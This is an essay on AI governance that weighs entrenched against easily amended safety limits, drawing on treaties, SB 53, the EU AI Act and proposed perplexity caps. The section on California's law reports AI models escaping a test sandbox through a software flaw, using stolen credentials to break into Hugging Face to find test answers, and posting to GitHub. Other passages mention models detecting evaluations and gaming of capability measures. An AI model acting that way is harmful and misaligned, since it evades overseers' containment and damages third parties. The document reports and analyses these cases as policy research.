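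As a rough comparison, under the earlier voting model with the same probabilities, a council of two governments that must agree would pass a harmful loosening 16 per cent of the time, and a council of fifteen deciding by majority would pass one 21 per cent of the time. The two-member council would pass a needed tightening 64 per cent of the time, and the larger council more than 99 per cent of the time. By this measure, the two-member council is only slightly better at blocking a harmful loosening and much worse at passing a needed tightening.

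Rivalry might make the real governments warier of each other's proposals than they are in the model. But both have large AI industries that would profit from a looser limit, and the countries that would share the risk have no vote. Scher and colleagues write that their agreement can resist short-term pressure for relaxation because changes require consensus. Requiring consensus does protect against pressure on one government at a time, but it protects much less against pressure on both.

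The drafters intend the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest conditions for lifting it, including a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with a record of success over several years, but no article makes the council's vote depend on them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) does include a condition in its text. An international agency may lift the cap if it has compelling evidence that it can safely build systems above it. The same agency would research those systems, so it would be judging its own work.

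Any party can also escape an entrenched rule by leaving. Both MIRI versions allow a country to withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or permanently disable them. If it tries to build superintelligence after leaving, it can still face sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice. Scher and colleagues say their terms for surrendering hardware go beyond the precedents they could readily find.

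These terms make a threat to leave less credible, so a member is less able to use one to demand a looser limit. They also depend on the departing state's cooperation. A small country might comply under pressure, but nobody could easily remove chips from the United States or China without that country's consent. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

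### When a veto lets the limit loosen

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after about two years and one month, a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would permit models as capable as those that originally took 10²⁵. By MIRI's count, developers had trained about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. After a little over four years, a training run small enough to escape monitoring could produce a model as capable as one that the agreement had originally banned.

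To keep the limit equally strict, the council would have to cut it by two thirds every year. Either government could block a cut by refusing consent. The head of the technical body could lower the limit in an emergency, but that cut would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. A government that wanted more capable models would therefore never have to propose loosening the limit. It could veto each cut and wait, while presenting itself as a defender of the original text.

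The drafters' main reply is that the agreement also restricts research that would greatly reduce the computation needed for advanced AI, and research on more efficient AI chips. If the ban succeeds, the limit would loosen slowly. The technical body would test permitted models to detect any remaining progress and propose lower limits when necessary. Scher and colleagues also note that treaties that are hard to amend can adapt in other ways. The parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never amended it, but they have used its five-yearly review conferences to reach further agreements.

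The research ban is a substantial answer because it stays in force during a deadlock. A broad ban on more efficient training methods also does not become outdated each year as a numerical limit does. But Scher and colleagues concede that small efforts would be hard to detect and that some progress may be unstoppable. They also judged in August 2025 that existing AI systems did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. AI systems have since taken on a growing share of research at the leading developers, so watching human researchers is no longer enough.

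Even a fairly successful ban would let the limit loosen over the decades that the drafters think a halt might need. If the ban slowed progress from a threefold improvement each year to 30 per cent, the limit would still become about 190 times looser in effect over 20 years. Review conferences would not solve this, because they can recommend a lower limit but either government can block it. Miotti's treaty states that the limits will have to fall and requires a review at least once a year, but it does not lower them automatically.

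The objection is therefore sound against a fixed limit when either government can veto tightening it, but not against entrenchment in general. The council could instead adopt a schedule that lowered the limit every year unless both governments agreed to pause it. Either government could then keep the tightening going by refusing to pause, and the rule would be the kind of advance plan that Kydland and Prescott's argument supports. If the research ban worked well, the schedule would be too strict. Without a pause, cutting the limit to a third each year would, within about four years, prohibit even the runs that the agreement now allows under supervision. But on the drafters' own estimate of the danger, a limit that was too strict would do less harm than one that was too loose.

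## The case for keeping the rules easy to correct

A limit that tightens on a schedule still works only if its drafters chose the right thing to limit and the right rate. People who want AI safety rules to stay easy to change expect drafters to get both wrong fairly often. They want later officials, who will know more, to be able to fix the mistakes by an ordinary vote. Some also argue that the people who wrote a rule have no right to bind those who come after.

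### Jefferson and Madison

Thomas Jefferson made that last argument in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. He wrote that the earth "belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but may not restrict what the next one does with it. Using French mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any given time would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, so the majority that had agreed to a law would no longer exist after about 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and law should then expire, and that enforcing one for longer was "an act of force, and not of right".

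Jefferson also argued that a new generation's power to repeal any law it dislikes is no substitute for expiry, because representation is unequal, factions take over public councils, and bribery and private interests lead representatives astray. People who profit from a bad law only have to block its repeal, but if the law expires, they have to win a vote to keep it. Advocates of entrenchment often cite the fear of capture, but here it is a reason to make rules temporary.

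Madison replied in February 1790 that if a constitution expired on a fixed date, the country might be left with no government while people argued about the next one. He thought frequent revision would also encourage factions and deprive the government of the respect that comes with age. As the expiry date approached, nobody could rely on laws about property, and those who gained from the old laws would fight those who wanted new ones. Madison added that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, so the living owe something in return. He also thought that people tacitly consent to a law if they could revoke it and don't.

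Madison had already defended a middle course in *The Federalist*, the essays of 1787 and 1788 that argued for ratifying the US Constitution. Number 43 praises the amendment rule for avoiding both an "extreme facility" that would make the Constitution too changeable and an "extreme difficulty, which might perpetuate its discovered faults". Number 49 criticises Jefferson's earlier plan to let two of the three branches of government call a convention to alter Virginia's constitution. Madison expected legislators to win most of the seats, so they would be judging their own conduct.

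Madison's worry about a gap between governments applies strongly to AI safety limits, since a developer could start a dangerous training run on the day a limit lapsed. But this is a problem with automatic expiry, and an easy amendment procedure avoids it because the old rule stays in force until somebody replaces it. Madison's point about tacit consent even favours easy amendment. If a simple majority could revoke a rule but doesn't, that is some evidence that people accept it. The evidence is much weaker if revocation needs the agreement of every party to a treaty.

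### Errors that nobody has found yet

Madison wrote about faults that people had already discovered, but when legislators write the first rules for a new technology, most of the faults are still hidden. Suppose a new AI law contains 20 mistakes, and each year people discover 30 per cent of those still hidden. A legislature that entrenched the law after one year would entrench 14 mistakes it didn't know about. After five years, only three or four would still be hidden, and the argument for flexibility would be much weaker.

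But the technology keeps changing. If these changes add three new mistakes a year, the number of undiscovered mistakes settles at ten, and people keep discovering about three a year. With the average waits from the nine-member voting model, the council would have about four known mistakes still in force at any time under a seven-of-nine threshold, and about 22 under unanimity. The figures for mistakes are invented, but with any figures the backlog grows in proportion to the wait.

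Easy correction also makes it less risky to act early. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI policy, in which legislators may entrench ineffective rules if they act too soon but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Legislators who can easily fix a rule later have less reason to wait for certainty. The paper recommends an approach first set out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), under which companies design their own safety practices and public bodies have the means to check them, so that the first law produces evidence for writing better ones.

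### Moral option value

The same reasoning applies to mistakes about values. In a 1974 study of whether to develop wild land, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when the decision is irreversible and people expect to learn more. Moral option value extends the idea to moral learning, because people may later find out that something they now think acceptable is a serious wrong.

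The US Constitution, for example, prohibited any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. In early 1861, two thirds of both houses of Congress approved an amendment that would have stopped any later amendment from giving Congress power over slavery in the states, but too few states ratified it. Its supporters hoped to prevent a civil war, but if it had worked as written, it would have put one of the worst practices of their time beyond legal correction.

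An AI safety regime can also lock in moral views. Its definition of catastrophe determines whose losses count. A permanent rule that AI systems are merely property would look very bad if some of them turned out to be able to suffer.

Moral option value depends on people surviving to use it, so a regime too weak to prevent a catastrophe preserves no options. Suppose people today have an 80 per cent chance of being right about some value, and that a future built on the right value is worth 100 and one built on the wrong value is worth nothing. Entrenching today's view then has an expected worth of 80. If people keep the question open, with an even chance of later discovering the truth and acting on it, and otherwise follow today's view, the expected worth is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80, or 90. But if openness also brings a risk of total catastrophe that entrenchment would have avoided, it is worse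 than entrenchment once that risk exceeds about 11 per cent.

The calculation overstates the value of openness because it assumes people never replace a good view with a worse one. Still, it suggests that moral option value is a strong reason not to entrench a whole institution or set of values, but a weak reason to loosen a ban on something that could kill everyone. Such a ban may itself preserve people's ability to revise their views later.

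### California's law and the July 2026 hack

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million must publish a frontier safety framework (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Companies must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reporting duty has a large gap. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the type of safety test OpenAI was running in July.

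That test measured how well OpenAI's models could hack, so the company had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models ran in a closed environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials and other methods to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, in search of the answers to the test. Most reports describe two models, though Bloomberg reported three. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

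At a hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Anthropic and Meta disclosed other cases of models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems, and SB 53 did not cover those either. The public learned of all these incidents only because the companies or their victims chose to disclose them.

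OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. No major AI developer had asked for changes before, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to protect models better throughout development. But its definition of an incident covered only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Another OpenAI model had escaped a closed test environment and posted to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. That escape is an obvious warning sign, but it might not count under the proposed wording.

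The legislative session ended ten days after OpenAI's request. Legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on the last day (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). The new laws include a state-recognised system of independent AI audits, but legislators left the gap in SB 53 open. At another hearing on 27 October, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee promised a "comprehensive" package of bills once the legislature returned (Leathley, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, 2026).

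Governor Gavin Newsom moved faster, but he cannot amend a statute alone. In September he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including the emergency "kill switch" he had rejected when he vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). His office issued a report on 18 November. By late November he was considering a special session of the legislature but wanted its leaders to agree first (Focal News, *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety*, 2026). At the start of December he was planning an order to prepare agencies to apply new AI laws that the legislature had not yet passed (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, 2026).

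Even a law that a simple majority can change may therefore take a long time to correct. Under California's constitution, an ordinary bill passed in summer 2027 takes effect in January 2028, about 18 months after the hack. Making a bill effective immediately requires a two-thirds vote in each house. People who know a law well may also have left by the time it needs fixing. SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, won a seat in Congress in November, as The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress* reported.

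Ignorance only partly explains the gap. A California Assembly committee analysis from September 2025 lists late amendments to the bill, including one that limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. So some legislators had considered a broader duty and given it up. This complicates the argument from ignorance, but it doesn't support entrenchment either, because entrenching SB 53 on the day it took effect would also have entrenched the concessions to the industry.

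### Ageing compute thresholds

SB 53's threshold for training computation is also likely to need correction. The bill's sponsors set it at 10²⁶ operations, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. As with any fixed limit on computation, more capable models will fall below the threshold as methods improve.

The threshold can also become too strict, because training runs keep growing and models above it may become routine. Lowering it would cover more small but dangerous models, but also more harmless ones. Legislators might do better to replace computation with another measure, such as performance on tests of dangerous abilities. A schedule that automatically lowers the threshold cannot make that change.

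California's 2025 bill, SB 53, originally allowed the attorney general to update the definition of a large developer starting in 2027. The final law instead directs the state's technology department to recommend updates each year (Governor of California, 2025), so the legislature still has to make any changes. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the American advocacy group ARI considers that workable in a state that passes hundreds of bills a year, but not in Congress, where an update can take years even if most members want it. ARI would therefore let a federal agency adjust which models and developers a national law covers.

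### Rules that adapt without an amendment

Another way to keep rules easy to correct is to write them so that fewer changes need a vote. One method is to require a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The law sets the objective, and the developer has to show that the system meets it. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument is convincing. Regulators in several industries turned to safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to doubt detailed design rules, which gave companies little reason to look for dangers that the rules did not mention.

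A safety case has four parts: the objective, the argument, the evidence and the scope within which the argument holds. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the objective is to keep the yearly chance that a model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. The developer argues that the model lacks the abilities to cause such an event, and supports this with test results and attempts by outsiders to make the model misbehave. The scope allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and connect it to tools, and for a limited amount of extra training. Once the model goes beyond those limits, the developer has to make a new case. The requirement to make a safety case therefore keeps up with the technology although its text stays the same.

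A rule like this could have covered OpenAI's July test without any amendment, if it had applied to testing as well as release. The company would have had to argue that the models could not escape, and a reviewer might have questioned the package service. But the flaw was unknown, so the reviewer might also have approved the test. Critics say safety cases give false assurance because good ones are very hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners think they do. Nobody can currently measure a one-in-ten-million risk from an AI model, so approval depends heavily on the reviewer's judgement. If reviewers gradually accept weaker arguments, the rules will weaken in practice without any change to their text.

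The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a more specific method for medical devices that contain AI. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make after approval, describes the test each change must pass, and assesses the risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new review. For example, a company might use images from a new scanner to retrain a program that finds tumours, provided that the program still finds at least 90 per cent of the tumours in a fixed test set. The company would need a new review if it wanted the program to diagnose a different disease.

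The FDA decides which changes are acceptable before the manufacturer spends money on a particular update, which should make it easier to refuse. But these plans depend on knowing roughly what a change will do. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, counts over 1,250 authorised AI devices by early 2025, most of them narrow systems and none generative. A general-purpose model can gain abilities that nobody listed in advance. Rost also notes that recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so a pass mark fixed in advance may mean little. Pre-approved plans therefore suit small updates to a frontier model much better than the training of a more capable one.

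### Easy for everyone

The main objection to an easy amendment procedure is that anyone can use it, including those who want weaker rules. In 2026 OpenAI asked California for stricter rules, but a year earlier it had asked in a letter to the governor, Lehane's *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), that compliance with federal or international frameworks count as compliance with state law. An easy procedure would make either request easier to grant. Even a request for stricter rules may be self-interested. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals could protect it from smaller competitors that cannot afford the same monitoring, though he thought the protections might also be needed.

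Defenders of easy correction reply that secrecy does more harm than making rules easy to change. If proposals are public and officials have to give reasons for them, journalists and opponents can see who wants to loosen a rule and contest the change, and voters can have it reversed. In the nine-member model, a bare majority would pass a harmful loosening in 10 per cent of years instead of 27 if having to defend it in public lowered each member's probability of supporting it from 0.4 to 0.3. Assuming a yearly attempt to restore the old limit after each loosening, and no lobbying campaigns, the council would spend about 9 per cent of its years under a harmfully loosened rule instead of 21 per cent.

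SB 53's history partly supports this reply. The Assembly's analysis openly listed the changes that weakened the bill, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and reporters could trace the gap back to them. The governor later revived a safeguard he had vetoed. But legislators passed the weaker version despite the publicity, and they began to reconsider it only after the hack.

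Publicity also depends on evidence that the companies largely control. Under SB 53, incident reports go to a state office rather than to the public, and developers' summaries of the risks from models they use internally are confidential. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the July hack, but Mission Local reported that they could study only an 18-day period and had agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. Legislators need that sort of information to correct a rule before an accident happens. A right to revise the rules is therefore much more useful if the law also gives independent investigators access to what developers know. Even then, restoring a rule that was loosened is an adequate remedy only for damage that people can repair.

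## The case for mixed designs: fixed aims, adjustable details and expiry dates

Arguments for entrenchment mostly concern a regime's central prohibitions, while arguments for easy correction mostly concern its thresholds, definitions and reporting duties. A mixed design gives each part its own amendment rule, so officials can correct a threshold without opening the prohibitions to amendment.

A mixed design only helps if people can tell the aims from the details. A ban on dangerous training runs could stay in the text while officials raised the threshold for "dangerous" until no developer came near it.

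### Separate procedures for aims and details

*Article XV Amendments* sets out a strict procedure for changing the articles of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, and an easier one for technical matters in its annexes. A government that wants to amend an article needs the support of a third of the parties to convene a conference. A majority of all parties must then vote yes, with none voting no, and every government that voted yes must ratify the amendment.

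For a technical change, the head of the treaty organisation has 60 days to evaluate the proposal, and the executive council has 90 days to recommend accepting or rejecting it. The recommendation stands unless a government objects within another 90 days. If one does, the parties decide at their next conference, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus, so one government can delay a technical change but cannot stop it.

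The parties used this procedure after March 2018, when attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent missing from the convention's lists. The Conference of the States Parties' *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* traces the change to a proposal by the United States, Canada and the Netherlands in October 2018. The change took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the proposal. The delay did less harm than it might have, because the convention's broadly worded aim already banned any toxic chemical meant for use as a weapon, whether or not it was on a list. The lists mainly determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may check.

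When tiered rules fail, it is usually because people disagree about what counts as technical. Under the convention, the conference also decides that, again by a two-thirds vote if necessary. A government that could block an amendment on its own may therefore lose its veto if enough others call the change technical. The drafters limited this risk by specifying in advance which procedure applies to some parts of the treaty. Every change to the list of chemicals goes through the easier procedure, however political it is, and most of the rules on surprise inspections can never be changed that way.

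The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, divides amendment power differently. It presumes that a general-purpose model is especially capable if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and gives developers of such models extra duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change that threshold by delegated act, a measure that alters non-essential parts of a law without new legislation. It can also change some of the Act's annexes this way, including the list of high-risk uses. But it cannot change the list of banned practices, and the EU had to use its full legislative procedure to amend the Act itself in 2026.

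The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, each have three months to object to a delegated act, and can extend that by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, which is 361 out of 720. If 600 members are present and 340 object, the Commission's change still takes effect. The two bodies can also withdraw the Commission's power to adopt these acts. Otherwise that power renews automatically every five years.

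The Commission may remove a use from the high-risk list only if the overall level of protection does not fall. The Act has no such condition for changing the computation threshold, which the Commission is supposed to keep in line with the state of the art. As with California's threshold, that instruction could justify raising or lowering the figure. Developers have already trained many models above the EU's threshold, and a tenfold increase could free some of those developers from the extra duties. The Commission can change the threshold under a procedure meant for details, though the change would decide most of what the law requires of those developers.

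Courts can enforce the line between fixed aims and adjustable details, but slowly. In 2010 the EU's governments adopted rules for patrols at its sea borders as a supplement to an existing law. The Court of Justice annulled them in 2012, because deciding when guards may stop ships and detain people was a political choice for the legislature. It left the rules in force until new ones replaced them in 2014.

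Drafters could instead limit how far the easier procedure can change a number. Suppose a commission may change a training limit by no more than a factor of two a year. That prevents a sudden collapse, but five permitted increases in a row would still make the limit 32 times as high. The rules therefore also need to cap the total change and leave anything beyond that cap to the legislature.

### Adjustments that bind everyone

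The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gives governments a fast way to tighten limits on any substance it already controls. A proposed adjustment must circulate for six months, and the parties then try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can decide. Under the rule quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, the decision binds all parties and normally takes effect six months after they receive notice of it. Parties do not have to ratify the decision and cannot opt out of it.

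Adjusting the Montreal Protocol is much faster than ratifying an amendment to it. The parties agreed on the first adjustments in London on 29 June 1990, and the changes entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The original protocol had required industrialised countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. The 1990 adjustments required them to stop by 2000, and another round in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996.

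UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. Some are tiny. One change in *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (1995) replaces "Three point one" with "Two point eight" in the formula for capping a substitute for CFCs. Most adjustments have tightened the rules, but the procedure can also loosen them. In 2018 the parties allowed small continued uses of ozone-damaging gases, for instance in existing fire-suppression equipment and in aerosols for treating burns.

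The protocol also ties adjustments to regular scientific assessments, so the parties know what evidence to consider when they revise a limit. Kolt and colleagues found no comparable provision in the main AI frameworks.

The voting rule has also changed. At first, the two-thirds majority had to account for at least half of all consumption of the controlled substances, which gave the heaviest users a collective veto. An amendment, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), replaced this requirement with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest. About three quarters of today's 198 parties are developing countries, so if everyone votes, any two-thirds majority already includes more than half of the developing countries. The separate majorities therefore mainly protect the industrialised countries.

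An AI treaty could borrow the procedure to lower a training limit as methods improve. The new limit would stay in force, unlike the emergency cuts in MIRI's draft, which lapse after 30 days without further approval. But if the treaty required a separate majority among the countries with leading AI developers, and only the United States and China qualified, both would have to agree, so either could block every cut, as under the MIRI draft.

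The procedure also fails when the danger moves to something the treaty does not control. Industry replaced many ozone-damaging gases with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. Because the protocol did not cover them, the parties needed a full amendment. Governments first proposed one in 2009 and adopted it in 2016. It took effect in 2019 and binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI treaty that controlled only the computation used to train models would have the same problem when developers got new abilities from the computation used to run them.

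### How common each procedure is

Few governments accept rules that others can change over their objections. Of 691 environmental treaties between three or more states, dating from 1857 to 2015, only 335 contain any provision for amendment. Those 335 have 491 separate procedures between them, which fall into four types:

| Type | Who can stop a change | Share of procedures | Average number of amendments per treaty |
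|---|---|---|---|
| Hard veto | Any party can stop it for everyone | About a third | 0.87 |
| Soft veto | Any party can stop its adoption, or stay out later | 20% | 0.62 |
| Soft majority | No single party, but those who disagree can stay out | 39% | 2.75 |
| Hard majority | No single party, and those who disagree must comply or leave | 6% | 1.40 |

Treaties without any amendment procedure average 0.10 amendments. Governments tend to choose majority voting for large treaties with long technical annexes, which need more updating anyway, so these figures do not show that majority voting causes more amendments. Of the 163 procedures that apply only to annexes, 53 per cent are soft-majority. Tiered rules are therefore familiar, but the easier tier usually lets a reluctant government stay out.

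Staying out of amendments can leave large gaps. The Stockholm Convention, which restricts long-lasting toxic chemicals, started with 12 substances. Of 20 later additions, China accepted 11, India eight and Australia none. Partial acceptance still does some good for pesticides, because each country that stops using one reduces pollution. It would do much less for a limit on superintelligence, because one country outside the limit could build the system the others had agreed not to build.

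An AI limit therefore needs something like the hard-majority type, which by this definition includes the Montreal adjustments. This type is the rarest, and the most powerful countries have generally avoided it. Treaties that include the United States or Russia are more likely than others to have a hard veto. China's treaties more often have soft majorities, perhaps because it has joined fewer small agreements.

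### Expiry and renewal

If governments cannot agree on a permanent rule, they may accept a temporary one. Several countries without nuclear weapons were unwilling to renounce them forever when they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968. The treaty was therefore first set to last 25 years from when it took effect in 1970. A conference would then decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

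When the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met in 1995 to decide how long to extend it, some non-aligned states wanted renewable fixed terms, because each renewal would let them press the nuclear powers to disarm. The nuclear powers wanted a permanent treaty, and most parties supported them. The parties extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In return, the countries without nuclear weapons got stronger review conferences, a statement of disarmament goals and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

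That zone still does not exist. The expiry date gave the countries without nuclear weapons influence, but they could use it only once, since a permanent treaty has no further renewals to bargain over. To keep that influence, they would have needed a clause ruling out permanent extension, but then the treaty could have lapsed each time it came up for renewal.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked for termination criteria more precise than an expiry date in the exit terms of eight treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer. None of the treaties contains criteria for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly deal with a party that wants to leave before then.

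Finke then grades seven types of relaxation condition on accuracy and verifiability. Accuracy means how well the condition tracks whether the danger has fallen, even when companies are trying hard to satisfy it on paper. Verifiability means how clearly everyone can see whether the parties have met it.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty preserved | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
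| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A single project that develops AI for the whole world | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| No recent incidents of harm from AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Conditions that a later body specifies | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

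No condition scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. The grades are one researcher's judgement, but this pattern is plausible. Anyone can check whether a date has passed, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safer. Governments actually care about progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope, but experts disagree about how to measure it. Some conditions are also open to sabotage. If the limits stay until a year passes without serious incidents, someone who wants to keep them could cause an incident. If they stay until a particular country joins a global project, that country can keep them in force by refusing to join.

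Finke's recommendation combines several of these. An agreement among the NATO countries and China would last five years, during which a new organisation would draft the relaxation conditions, and all parties would have to accept them. If they could not agree in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose four months because the quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and a signatory might need to respond to an outsider that was catching up.

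This sensibly avoids setting permanent conditions before people know enough, and it keeps the limits in force while they learn. But Finke acknowledges that interested parties could concentrate their efforts on the renewal decision, and that developers who expected the agreement to lapse would spend the preceding period preparing for that. A company could buy chips and build a large data centre in the fourth year, then argue in the fifth that renewal would waste the investment. Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example has the same problem, except that an expiry date tells everyone in advance when the government will have to decide.

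Safety advocates can prepare for the date as well, so what happens after a deadlock matters more than the date. NATO's 32 members and China would make 33 parties. If an extension needs all of them to agree, and each has an independent 98 per cent chance of agreeing, it passes only 51 per cent of the time. Otherwise the limit ends, although nearly every party wanted to keep it. Finke suggests that agreement from a chosen subset of parties could be enough. The parties could also set a review date but keep the old limit in force until they replace it. This stops the limit from lapsing through deadlock, but it brings back the risk that a mistaken limit stays in force.

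### Limits that loosen when safeguards improve

Developers can pass a conditional limit only after showing that certain safeguards work, and the limit has no expiry date. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed such limits in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

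Tying the limit to human ability creates an ambiguity that developers could exploit. If "people" includes people who use AI tools, then every better tool raises human ability and so raises the limit, even if no one has shown that AI has become safer. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That goes too far, since a company that had to prove its safeguards before each step would face a real constraint. Its strictness would depend on the measure and on who checked it.

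OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. It describes how well a model predicts a text it has not seen. If the model gives the actual next word a probability pᵢ at each of N positions, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ).

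A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. A limit would forbid models whose perplexity was below an agreed value. One advantage is that perplexity has tracked general progress for years, while one set of test questions after another has become too easy. Another is that an outside body could measure every company's models on the same text.

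Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and released Anthropic's own figures, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity. Perplexity covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to solve problems and carry out tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two predicted text about equally well, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity would treat them as the same, and would give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would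 not cover.

Developers could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some words in the test text a probability of zero. A developer could make the manipulation harder to spot by training a model with a perplexity of 8 to give one word in every hundred a probability of one in a trillion. Its perplexity would rise to about 10.3, making it look considerably weaker, though it might do most tasks just as well.

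Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data and try to bring out any abilities the company had hidden. They expect auditors to catch crude tricks, but describe cases where it would be hard to tell whether a company was cheating. For example, it might train its model to predict several words at once or divide text into different units, and either could be a legitimate research choice. They still support the proposal, partly because companies could amend the standard as its faults appeared. The definition of the measure would then matter as much as the limit itself, because whoever could change the definition could loosen the limit without changing the number.

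A conditional limit can also lead to a sudden jump in capability when it is relaxed. While it holds, companies can keep discovering better training methods that they are not yet allowed to use fully. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, two years of waiting would make a given amount of computation nine times as effective. Even a small relaxation of the rule could then increase capability greatly, and thieves or leakers might pass the methods to others before that. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on training methods as well. They point out that delay still gives time for safety work, and that relaxing the limit gradually would spread out the jump.

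### Who decides that the condition is met

OpenAI's post does not say who would judge the safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it also gives no value for the first limit and no penalty for breaking it. If each company judged its own safeguards, it would hold the amendment power over its own limit. Larsen and colleagues want a reasonable third party to decide, but Pachocki's proposal does not provide one.

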